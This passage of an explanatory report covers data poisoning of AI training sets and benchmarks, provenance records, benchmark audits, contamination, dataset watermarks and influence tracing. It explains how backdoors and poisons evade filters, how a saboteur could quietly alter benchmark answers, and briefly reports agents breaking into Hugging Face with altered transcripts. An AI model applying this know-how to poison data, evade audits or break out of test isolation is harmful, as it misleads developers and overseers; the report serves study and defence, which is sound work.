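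Discarding flagged pictures works best when poison is rare. In the example of a million pictures, the trainer loses only about 11,000. If 80% of a small dataset is poisoned, discarding the poison leaves too little to train on. Yu and colleagues tested purifying pictures instead, on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the data poisoned. Without any defence, accuracy averaged 87.5% across their five poisons. Purifying every picture lowered it to 85.9%, largely because the purifier handled the one-pixel poison badly, but purifying only the flagged pictures raised it to 90.6%. Huang and colleagues had reached 84.3% by training on a clean fifth of the same dataset, though with a different training set-up. A trainer who has paid for the data would do better still to ask the supplier for clean copies.

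Discarding treated pictures doesn't give artists everything they want. If a cheap filter makes scraping safe again, a company has little reason to buy licences, because it can drop those pictures and keep using the work of artists who didn't treat theirs. A filter that often mistakes a certain style of clean digital art for poison could also exclude artists who work in that style and want to license their pictures.

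Researchers could reduce the conflict by releasing a detector without the part that removes perturbations. However, an unauthorised trainer could still use the detector to decide which pictures to send to a general-purpose image model.

### Is protective poisoning too fragile for sabotage?

The recovery figures suggest that unlearnable pictures pose little threat to a prepared trainer who can try one defence after another. Detection also works best when most of a dataset is poisoned, which is usually necessary to cause broad damage.

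This argument is much weaker for attacks on a single concept. A test of the whole dataset will not detect a few hundred poisoned pictures in a large collection, and a filter for individual pictures works best if its makers had examples from the saboteur's tool. The trainer could purify every picture instead, but that takes a lot of computing and may damage clean data.

A perturbation could also be too fragile to protect artists but still useful to a saboteur, who can make more pictures. If it survives cleaning in only 17% of pictures, it fails most of the people who used it for protection. At the same rate, a saboteur who made 300 pictures would have about 50 left, the number of Nightshade pictures that spoiled most images of a concept when the Chicago team updated its generators. The 17% comes from a scheme for protecting faces, so this calculation is only an illustration.

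Published defences also protect only the trainers who use them. Adversarial training reduced accuracy by about ten percentage points in the BridgePure experiments, and UEraser reduced it by a few points on clean data. A developer with no reason to suspect poison will probably not accept those losses as a precaution. Defences for images do little for other kinds of data, and the standard filters that Wu and colleagues tried on BenchDoor's poisoned text caught almost none of it.

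A trainer who buys a dataset can fit a two-layer network to it, which takes very little computing and would expose most of the fully poisoned image sets in these experiments. No method tested can detect 50 pictures poisoned with a private tool among a million as reliably and with as little computing.

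## Records of where data came from

A trainer who can't detect a perturbation may still be able to find out from a record who made a picture and who has changed it since. Researchers call this record provenance.

Suppose a photographer posts pictures of wild birds on her website. A university compiles a list of image addresses for training bird classifiers, which includes her pictures and 100,000 from other sites. A student downloads them all, removes the blurred ones and resizes the rest. The university releases the result, and a small company trains a model on it. The photographer, a later owner of her domain, the student or an intruder at the university could each poison the data. NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies attackers partly by what they control, such as training data, labels or test data. Each kind of record constrains attackers with a different kind of control.

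### From the photographer to the list

A camera or editing program can create the earliest record of where a file came from. Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attach this record to the file as a manifest. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, the manifest is a digitally signed set of statements about the file, such as who made it and how they edited it.

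The signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the data, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody later changes the bird picture or the statements about it. A picture that the photographer perturbed before signing still passes, because her signature covers the perturbed version. C2PA's designers did not intend the standard to determine directly whether content is trustworthy, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*.

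For most of C2PA's existence, getting onto the list of trusted signers took little more than emailing a certificate, as Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* describes. Since 2026, only products that have passed a conformance programme can produce trusted signatures. This makes it harder to fake a picture's origin with a home-made program, but a saboteur can still use an approved one.

When the university adds a picture to its list, it can also store the picture's hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character string, and changing a single pixel produces a different one. Anyone who downloads the picture later can compute the hash again and compare. This check detects a picture swapped by somebody who bought the photographer's expired domain, but not a perturbation that was already there on the university's first visit, because the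 stored hash was computed from the poisoned file.

In NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), security agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK advise curators to attach a hash to every item, and downloaders to discard any item that fails the check. But by August 2022, a strict check would have discarded about 45% of LAION-400M, the collection that Carlini and colleagues examined, and very few of the discarded pictures, if any, would have been poisoned.

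A looser comparison that ignores resizing and compression would keep most of those pictures. It would still detect when somebody had replaced a picture of a bird with one of a car, but would probably miss a perturbed copy of the original picture, because a perturbation can change a picture less than ordinary compression does. A curator can avoid the problem by storing and distributing the picture files, but needs the right to do so.

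Hashes are even less useful for pages that a crawler collects directly, because there is no trusted original to compare them with. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between websites, for example by accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. A saboteur would then have to control many sites. But the rule would also exclude most of the photographer's bird pictures, which appear only on her own site, and admit a popular artist's Nightshade picture that fans had copied widely. According to the NSA guidance, organisations that can't check crawled data properly should not use it for now. If they followed this advice, many small developers and universities would have to give up their main source of data.

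### Filtering and the log of changes

The student's resized pictures all have new hashes, so the university's original list no longer matches them. The agencies recommend that each permanently altered item be stored as a new entry with a note of the change, and that the person who made the change sign it. The log should be append-only, meaning people can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones without leaving a trace. *SetGo* (2026) describes a tool that records much of this for scientific datasets: each file with its hash, each processing step with its inputs and outputs, and the person or program responsible.

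Image files can carry some of this history. C2PA released version 2.3 of Content Credentials in February 2026. It shows changes such as resizing in more detail and also covers plain text documents.

If the student perturbed the pictures while resizing them, the log would show who had handled them and when, but not that the student had done more than resize them. To find that out, somebody would have to resize the original pictures again and compare the hashes, which works only if the log records every setting that affects the result.

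Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often people could repeat the compression of a language model from its published records. Many users run a version whose parameters a third party has stored at lower precision to save memory. The original developer's signature does not cover that version, and a dishonest third party can validly sign a backdoored file. None of 198 of the most downloaded repositories in one popular format recorded the software environment used for the compression, so the published records were never enough to repeat it.

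The gap seems fixable. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings and then reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. The developers of Debian, a free operating system, have made over 96% of their software packages reproducible in this sense, after about a decade of work. If a university recorded the version and settings of its resizing program, others could check the student's work in the same way.

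### Release and training

At release, the university can give the collection a version number and a permanent identifier, and promise never to change the files under that identifier. *A curated global dataset of open science initiatives and policies* (2026) does this for its data of 8 October 2026, although the online dashboard showing the data may change. It also publishes a checksum, a hash for checking downloads, made with an old method called MD5. MD5 is good enough to catch a damaged download, but it is a poor defence against a dishonest publisher, who could make two different files with the same MD5 value.

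With a fixed version, two researchers who get different results can check whether they used the same data, and anyone can detect changes to a benchmark's answer key. But a fixed version also preserves errors, including any vandalism on a Wikipedia page when Wikimedia copied it.

The university can describe the release in Croissant, a machine-readable format from the industry consortium MLCommons. A Croissant file lists details such as the dataset's name, creators, licence and files. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) strongly recommends, but does not require, a hash for every file in a versioned dataset, and advises against hashes for files that are still changing. Version 1.1, from January 2026, can also record the source of a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. If every bird label carried the name of the person who supplied it, a trainer who discovered one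 dishonest labeller could remove that person's labels and keep the rest.

A Croissant file is only as reliable as whoever fills it in. The first example in the specification gives two SHA-256 values of 32 characters each, half the correct length, so a program that checked them would reject the genuine files.

A signature over the whole release protects the description as well as the data. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in which the publisher lists the hash of every file in a release and signs the list once. The release may include datasets as well as a model's parameters. The standard accepts several kinds of key, including one with no identity attached. With such a key, users can confirm that the same person signed two releases, but not who that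 person is.

Files missing from the list have no protection. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other small files that publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole release would have prevented it, but the paper reports that publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely do this. A benchmark's list also needs to include the answer key and the scoring program.

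An intruder who can change both an answer key and the hash published next to it leaves no mismatch for users to notice, unless there are independent copies of the hash. *LIC-Audit* (2026), which checks published results in image compression, stores the hash of the source file for each of 353 performance curves. Its tests detect a changed source file, a wrong dataset label and a single altered value. The same kind of audit would detect 11 answers changed in an established benchmark, but not 11 wrong answers that the creator put in the first version.

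Before training, the company can check the signature and hashes and record which version it used. The agencies advise stopping the training run if the stored data fails its check. If the data passes but the photographer's pictures later turn out to contain poison, the company can use the record to find which of its models were trained on them and retrain only those.

The agencies' advice to add enough clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them, now looks only partly right. This can help against some kinds of poison, but it does little against some backdoors and can strengthen others.

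### How many datasets have usable records

By February 2026, 700,000 datasets had Croissant metadata, according to MLCommons (2026), and Common Crawl had adopted version 1.1. For scale, Hugging Face hosts over 500,000 public datasets. Platforms generate most Croissant files automatically from the data. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, point out that automatic tools fill in only structural details, such as file formats, and not how people collected and processed the data.

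To see whether that information exists anywhere, Arda and colleagues looked for 30 Croissant fields in 602 papers that introduce mostly popular datasets. The average paper documented 19.2 of the fields. Over 99% named the dataset and its creators, but fewer than 25% said when the data was collected. Collection dates would help a trainer worried about poison, because pictures saved before Nightshade existed can't contain its perturbations. A language model did most of the extraction. In the 102 papers that people checked, the average was 21.7 fields.

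Ordinary uploads have less documentation than well-known datasets with their own papers. Of the 554,300 Hugging Face datasets covered in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), only 12.9% had a stated task and 10.2% had a stated language.

Records that link models to their training data are also incomplete. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 152,246 Hugging Face models that had at least one "like" or were ancestors of such a model. They could connect 39,942, about 26%, to an identifiable dataset. Nearly a fifth of the dataset names listed for these models did not match any dataset the researchers could find. If someone found poison in a popular dataset, most people who use these models would have no public record showing whether theirs was affected.

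Trainers also need records of permission to use data. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of training data, found in *A large scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets and had error rates above 50%. Jewitt and colleagues found the full licence text in only 3.5% of datasets whose labels named a common permissive licence.

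Signed records for individual pictures are rarer still. *C2PA content credentials*, a running count by the news-industry standards body IPTC, had found manifests in 15 of 6,845 sampled images (0.22%) by July 2026. A trainer who accepted only pictures with Content Credentials would have to reject almost all available images.

Signing has made more progress with models than with datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that two large model-sharing sites, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, have integrated its signing standard. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, written by the developers of the signing tools, describes extending them to datasets as a future aim. None of these figures shows how many datasets have hashes, a signature and a full log of changes, but the gaps in simpler records suggest that very few do.

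Conference rules may improve the records. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required Croissant files for new datasets in 2025. In a survey afterwards, 16% of authors reported difficulties with submission, mainly over hosting and metadata. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) adds required fields, such as limitations, bias and intended use. These fields help people choose suitable data but don't show whether anybody has tampered with it.

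Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to respect machine-readable copyright reservations. A summary might show that a developer had used a collection later found to contain poisoned data, but it is much too coarse to identify 50 poisoned pictures.

*Data Authenticity, Consent, and Provenance for AI Are All Broken* argues that separate tools for authenticity, consent and documentation can't solve these problems alone, and calls for universal provenance standards. With the bird pictures, for example, the company will never see the information in the photographer's signed manifest unless the student's resizing program keeps the manifest or the university copies the information into the Croissant file.

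### Labels for poisoned data

An owner who poisons data for protection could say so in the data's record. CoProtector already puts an open notice in each poisoned code repository, and existing formats could hold a similar one. CAWG's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* is a signed statement of whether others may use a file for purposes such as training image generators. It allows custom entries, so an owner could add one to declare a perturbation. For whole datasets, an example in the Croissant specification could serve as a model. It describes ImageNet-C, a deliberately corrupted version of ImageNet, and lists both the original dataset and the process that corrupted it.

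The obvious objection is that a scraper could read the label and skip the poison. Suppose that a clean picture is worth v to a trainer, a poisoned one costs h, and a share p of the pictures online is poisoned. A trainer who can't tell them apart gains, on average per picture,

(1 − p)v − ph,

which is negative when p is greater than v/(v + h). If a poisoned picture does 99 times as much harm as a clean one does good, scraping stops being worthwhile once more than 1% of pictures are poisoned. With honest labels, the trainer skips the poisoned pictures and gains (1 − p)v, which is never negative. Real damage does not grow this evenly with the amount of poison, but the comparison shows what labels change. They keep the labelled pictures out of the model and make it safe to scrape everyone else's.

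A label therefore defeats some purposes of poisoning but not others. A photographer who only wants her own pictures left out of training succeeds when a scraper obeys the label. Labels would weaken Nightshade's wider effect on the cost of unlicensed training and completely defeat the purpose of Poison Fountain.

Labels could also strengthen the deterrent, because an artist could label every picture but poison only some of them, which would save much of the computing time. A scraper without a good detector would have to treat every labelled picture as possibly poisoned, though one with a good detector could find the unpoisoned ones.

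A label may also help a scraper who intends to ignore it, because it shows which pictures need purification and, if it names the tool, makes it easier to train a remover. A sensible label would therefore say that the owner has altered the file to disrupt training and explain how to license a clean copy, but leave out the tool's name, which legitimate trainers don't need to avoid harm.

Developers would still have to receive the label. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 27.59% of models trained on datasets with a complete licence and copyright notice had kept the notice. Pictures might lose their labels just as easily when people copy them from site to site. A public register of hashes could still identify a picture that had lost its label, but not one that had also been resized, as often happens.

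False labels are another risk. A company could label a competitor's clean pictures as poisoned so that trainers avoid them. A signature would show who made the label, but the trainer would also need to know whether the signer owned the pictures. Proving ownership could force artists who work under a pseudonym to reveal who they are. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA's own analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information.

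A saboteur has no reason to label poisoned data honestly, so labels can reduce only the harm that owners cause by accident. For example, the photographer might license her bird pictures to the company and send it the perturbed copies from her website, having forgotten that she treated them two years earlier.

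## Audits of datasets, benchmarks and trained models

If the photographer has forgotten that she treated her pictures, there will be no record of the perturbation, and the company has to examine the pictures or the finished model instead. Such an audit can test whether a dataset or benchmark is sound, whether a developer trained on particular data, or which data caused a model's behaviour. Answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. For example, proof that the company trained on the photographer's pictures does not show that they caused its classifier's mistakes.

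### Wrong answers in trusted benchmarks

People who recheck well-known benchmarks find many errors. So far they have found carelessness and ambiguity rather than sabotage, but their audits show that a wrong answer can remain in a widely used test for a long time.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, have a wrong label. That figure relies on one team's relabelling. An older relabelling gives 15.7%, and the two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the photographs. Of the photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, so making a harder benchmark from photographs that models get wrong also collects label errors. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of this kind, 32% of the photographs taken from ImageNet have no correct label. Scoring models against better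 labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 percentage point and moved the top ten by at most two places, as one would expect if the errors don't favour particular models. CIFAR-10, the source of most of the evidence on unlearnable examples, has much more accurate labels. The most common human answer differs from the label for 0.8% of its test pictures.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The researchers estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but 57% of the sampled virology questions did. When they dropped the faulty virology questions, one model rose from 16th place to joint first. It had originally scored only three points below the leader, and only about 43 questions remained, so the jump is stronger evidence of how easily close rankings change than of the model's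 ability.

Harder tests seem to have more errors, probably because fewer people can check them. Of the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the items it checked in two tests of translating English into formal logic. Correcting them raised models' accuracy by 11 to 23 points. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit that flagged 26.6% of 1,047 items in a test of medical calculations as likely errors. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven of their reviews, which is encouraging, but seven is a very small sample.

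A benchmark can contain flawed tasks even after expert review. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in August 2024 after three experts had examined each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit 18 months later of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the task description didn't mention. Because OpenAI audited only tasks that the model had trouble solving, this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, were flawed. The best models were scoring 80.9% by then, so flawed tasks may have accounted for most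 of their remaining failures.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. An automated review backed by researchers found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and human engineers found 249. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, so the flaws could raise scores as well as lower them.

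FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, had a similar history. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced it in *FrontierMath*. Mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By 12 June, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the group had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that all models scored higher afterwards but ranked much as before. Some of the increase from 5% to 42% may come from problems added after 2024, but the human reviewers had probably also missed many errors.

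Sabotage could go unnoticed among errors like these. In a 1,000-question test with MMLU's error rate, the 11 altered answers that reverse a close ranking would be mixed in with about 65 accidental errors. An auditor who found the altered answers would have little reason to suspect sabotage. To tell sabotage from accident, the auditor would have to correct the answer key and see which models' scores rise or fall. Accidental errors usually lower the best models' scores most, so a model that lost far fewer points than others of similar ability would be suspicious.

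### Finding errors from models' own answers

Checking every question by hand is expensive, so Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to decide which questions to check. They borrowed a formula from school testing for the chance that a model gives the reference answer:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The floor c is roughly the chance of guessing the reference answer, and the ceiling d is the chance that an extremely strong model gives it. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted the formula once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to agree with the answer key, which suggests the key is wrong.

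They applied this to nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were mislabelled, according to strong language models. But models' judgments differ a good deal. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports that one model confirmed 191 label errors in a test of human preferences, but at least two of three models agreed on only 118, and all three on 38. A person therefore still needs to make the final decision.

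The method should expose a crude change to an answer key, because most strong models' answers would differ from the altered one. It would work less well on questions that few strong models can answer, which a careful saboteur would choose.

Land and Bikel also found that mistakes from older tests reappeared unchanged in newer tests built from them, sometimes in many variants, so correcting the original does not correct the copies. They also found a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) that matched 78% of the wrong reference answers, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on the benchmark's questions, or its makers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

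### Keeping answers out of training data

OpenAI found stronger evidence of contamination when it audited SWE-bench Verified. It used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce parts of the original solutions or task descriptions in detail. This was to be expected, because the tasks come from public code that developers train models on.

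The simplest safeguard is to keep the test private. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems. But outsiders can't report errors in questions they can't see, and secrecy is rarely complete. OpenAI paid for and owns the first 300 FrontierMath questions, and Besiroglu and colleagues disclose that it has seen all of these questions and all but 50 of the solutions. Developers also receive the questions in a private test when their models are tested on their own servers.

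A benchmark's makers can publish the test in an encrypted file with the password beside it. An ordinary crawler then collects only unreadable data, while researchers can still open the file. The makers can also add a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can then search their training data for the code and discard any file that contains it. A model that can reproduce the code has almost certainly trained on such a file. OpenAI recommends both measures. Neither helps once somebody has posted the questions in readable form without the code, and canary strings protect a test only from developers who look for them. Anyone can also paste a canary string into another person's page to make careful developers discard that page.

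Benchmark makers can also keep replacing old questions with new ones. This limits how long a leak matters, but it makes scores from different months harder to compare, and each new batch brings new errors. Epoch AI has gone further by using mathematical problems that nobody had solved when it chose them. The program Lean checks each proof, so there is no answer key to leak or alter. The weak point is the translation of problems into Lean's language. Epoch AI had AI translate 18 of the 68 problems and acknowledges that there may be errors. By late October 2026, people or models had solved 17 problems, and Epoch AI reported that every model it had tested had a published knowledge cutoff before the first solution.

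In August 2026, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sorted contamination into five kinds according to which safeguard each one defeats.

| Kind | How the answer reaches the model | Safeguard that fails | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, perhaps reworded, is in the training data | Filters that look only for exact copies | Keeping the test private; removing its items from training data |
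| Derivative | The documents behind the question are in the training data | Keeping the test private | Controlling the sources; questions that combine several of them |
| Temporal | The model trained after the answer became known | Controlling the sources | Questions about matters still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The question is new but follows a very familiar pattern | Writing questions after training ended | Changing names and numbers and comparing the scores |
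| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test | Every safeguard on training data | Cutting off the network, reading transcripts and monitoring the test's boundaries |

A private test prevents only direct contamination. If a hospital writes secret questions based on published case reports, a model trained on those reports may remember the diagnoses without having seen the questions. Acquired contamination depends on the particular run, so a benchmark's makers cannot rule it out in advance. Even isolation can fail, as it did when agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Angulo and colleagues, the transcripts in that case had also been altered.

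They therefore want anyone who publishes a score to state whether they controlled each kind of contamination, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. Current practice falls far short of this. Of the 38 reports and papers in their study, only 5% fully described controls against direct contamination, and none dealt with all five kinds. The categories also need work. Two outside readers using the same manual agreed on the rating for acquired contamination in only 55% of documents, and their disagreements were often about whether it could apply at all.

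### Testing whether a model trained on particular data

An artist or a benchmark's maker may want to know whether a model was trained on their data. Training lowers a model's loss on the items in its training data, so an unusually low loss on an item suggests that the item was included. Researchers call this membership inference when it concerns one item and dataset inference when it concerns a collection. A collection gives stronger evidence because small differences in loss add up across items. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) uses the term "fingerprinting" for methods that need no mark in the data.

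The hard part is estimating the loss of a model that never saw the data, since even that model would have a low loss on commonplace text. The owner needs either similar texts that the model certainly didn't train on or comparable models trained with and without the data, and few artists have either.

An owner can avoid this problem by marking the data before release. In 2020, a team at Facebook added faint perturbations to ImageNet photographs and could detect their effect in a classifier even when only 1% of its training images carried them. The team called such data "radioactive" because it leaves a trace in models trained on it.

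Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, did the same for text. A language model rewords each test question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, a secret key and the previous two tokens divide the vocabulary randomly into a green half and a red half, and the program makes green tokens more likely. To test a suspect model, the benchmark's maker feeds it the reworded questions and notes which token it considers most likely at each point. A model that never saw the questions should pick a green token about half the time. If it picks S green tokens in N predictions, the p-value is

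p = P(X ≥ S), where X is the number of heads in N tosses of a fair coin.

The p-value is the chance that a model without the mark would pick green tokens at least as often by luck. Even a tiny preference for them can be detected if the text is long. One contaminated model picked green tokens 53% of the time in about 47,000 predictions, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹. The same 53% in 1,000 predictions would give about 0.03.

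In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, using the marked tests instead of ordinary text in a few of the 10,000 training steps. The table shows the gain in score, in percentage points, and the p-value. ARC contains school science questions.

| Steps with test questions | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0; p = 0.5 | 0; p = 0.5 | 0; p = 0.13 |
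| 4 | 4.3; p = 0.001 | 3.1; p = 0.06 | 5.1; p = 0.000002 |
| 8 | 9.5; p = 0.000003 | 9.9; p = 0.00003 | 10.2; p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | 18.2; p < 10⁻¹² | 24.9; p < 10⁻¹² | 23.5; p < 10⁻¹² |

The test detects contamination well when the contamination has raised a score a lot, but less reliably when the gain is small and the benchmark is short. Training each model took about three hours on 64 graphics cards, but the test requires running the questions through the model only once.

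Other researchers got weaker results. In a comparison in *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the green-token test missed contamination when the mark was only moderately strong, with p-values of 0.61 and 0.13. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) compared the test with loss-based dataset inference, using documents about invented events and a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The mark was undetectable when the marked documents appeared once in 10 billion training tokens. It was clear only in models trained from scratch on data in which the documents appeared eight or more times. The loss-based methods identified the right models almost perfectly throughout, but they used comparison data and reference models that an outsider would seldom have. Documents about invented events also overlap less with other text than real web pages do.

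The methods also differ in the access they require. The two green-token studies needed the model's prediction at every position in a given text, which is easy to get from an open model but expensive or impossible to get through many commercial services. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, instead make randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often, then look for those pairs in text the model generates, so they need only its ordinary output. Their method detected marks at p < 0.01 even when marked data was under 5% of the tokens in fine-tuning. They do not report a test on data that makes up only a few millionths of a large pretraining set, as most individual owners' data does.

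### False accusations

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if the model did not train on the benchmark. Sander and colleagues incorrectly describe it as an upper bound on the probability that the model did not train on it. As with filters for poisoned pictures, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when few of the models tested trained on the data. If an owner tests 1,000 models, of which ten trained on the data, a threshold of 0.05 would lead to about 50 false accusations, and a threshold of 0.001 would lead to about one. The 0.05 threshold is common, and *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) uses it.

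Even this assumes that the p-values are accurate. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that one of their secret keys scored high on models that had not been trained on the marked text, apparently because it happened to match the models' existing tendencies. They replaced the coin-toss formula with a comparison against a million random keys, in which the p-value is the real key's rank divided by the number of keys. These p-values are correct on average over many keys, but an owner uses only one, and that key may still score high on models that were not trained on the text. The researchers suggest testing keys on models known not to have been trained on it and discarding any keys that score high.

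An accuser could also cheat by testing many keys on an innocent model. Among a million keys, the lowest p-value would be about one in a million by chance. A test should therefore count only if the owner fixed the key before the model existed, for example by publishing a hash of the key when releasing the data.

### Marks as mild poison

Marking data so that its owner can recognise models trained on it counts as data poisoning if the mark changes what those models learn. The harm is usually slight, as with a small preference for certain tokens, but a backdoor is more serious. *X-Mark* (2026) describes an ownership mark for medical images that makes a model trained on them misclassify any image carrying a certain pattern. CoProtector and DyePack do much the same for code and test questions. A hospital that licenses such images would want to know about the pattern before relying on the model.

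Zhang and colleagues treat marks as evidence rather than sabotage, and include removal and forgery among the attacks a mark must withstand. A developer who suspects a text watermark can have another model reword the data. Sander and colleagues say that this weakens their mark, and that training only on the answers would avoid their test altogether. They designed the test mainly to detect accidental contamination.

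A mark can also implicate the wrong party. A rival might copy marked text into sources a developer uses legitimately. Or the developer might have bought the text from a supplier who had no right to sell it, or trained on the output of another model that had picked up the mark. Detection shows that the mark reached the model, but not how it got there or whether anyone gave permission.

### Tracing behaviour back to training data

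If a model draws cats when asked for dogs, its developer can in principle find the pictures responsible by removing one item at a time from the training data, retraining and checking whether the behaviour changes. Testing a million items this way would take a million training runs.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let ℓ(t) be the model's loss on the behaviour in question, ℓ(z) its loss on training item z, and n the number of training items. Removing z would change ℓ(t) by approximately

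(1/n) ∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where H describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters change. If the developer treats the cat as the expected output, a large positive value means that z helped to cause it. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a billion parameters would need a table of 10¹⁸ numbers. Researchers have to approximate it. Storing a full gradient for each of a million items would take about four petabytes, but compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers reduces this to about 16 gigabytes. Computing the gradients still takes roughly as much work as one training pass over the data.

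Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that the size of modern models makes such tools difficult to apply, but researchers have used them on large models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic estimated how training passages influenced models with up to 52 billion parameters, searching part of the training data. In 2024, a Google team did this for a model with 8 billion parameters and searched a whole collection of 160 billion tokens. An ordinary text search was still better at finding passages that stated the fact a model had given, because the most influential passages often didn't state it.

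That difference matters when investigating poisoning, because Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can strengthen a backdoor and that removing either the poisoned or the clean examples could make it disappear. Both may therefore have high influence scores, and only a person who reads the examples can see which ones somebody tampered with. The search also has to start from a known behaviour, so a developer who has never seen the trigger cannot begin.

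Identifying the responsible supplier often takes less computation. A developer with ten suppliers can train ten models, each without one supplier's data, and see which omission makes the behaviour disappear. This would catch poison that looks harmless when the developer trains on one supplier's data alone. It fails if two suppliers each provided enough poison to cause the behaviour, because removing one supplier's data leaves the other's.

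### Proofs of training data

All these tests look for traces of data in a finished model. A developer could instead prove what data went into it. In 2023, researchers proposed protocols called proofs of training data and tested them on small language models such as GPT-2. The developer keeps the training data in its original order, the training program, the random seeds and regular checkpoints, and publishes hashes of them so that nobody can change them later without being detected. An auditor reruns some stretches of training, each from one checkpoint, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Graphics cards can round numbers slightly differently each time, so the auditor has to allow for small differences.

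The amount of computation an audit needs depends on how many stretches the auditor repeats. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeats 20, which takes 2% of the original computation. If a developer secretly used an artist's pictures in 250 stretches, the auditor would almost certainly repeat at least one of those stretches and find a mismatch, provided the pictures changed the results noticeably. If the developer put all the pictures into one stretch, the chance of the auditor repeating it would be 2%. A few undeclared items might also escape detection by changing the parameters by less than the permitted difference. The proof is therefore better at showing that the declared data makes up most of the training set than at ruling out 50 hidden pictures.

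A proof also doesn't show that the data was sound, since a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data could still produce a valid one. The record would help investigators afterwards, though, because they would know exactly which data to search.

### Who audits, and how the accused can answer

The people with the money and expertise to audit a public benchmark often work for companies whose models it ranks. OpenAI audited tasks that its own model had failed. If a company corrects only those tasks, its model's score can rise while errors that favour the model remain. OpenAI avoided that problem by dropping the benchmark. Zhai and colleagues, who work for Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, revised nearly half of Humanity's Last Exam. Nothing suggests that they favoured their employer, but readers can check this only if auditors publish each change with its reason and keep the old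 version available. Auditing questions on which models from several companies fail would also be fairer.

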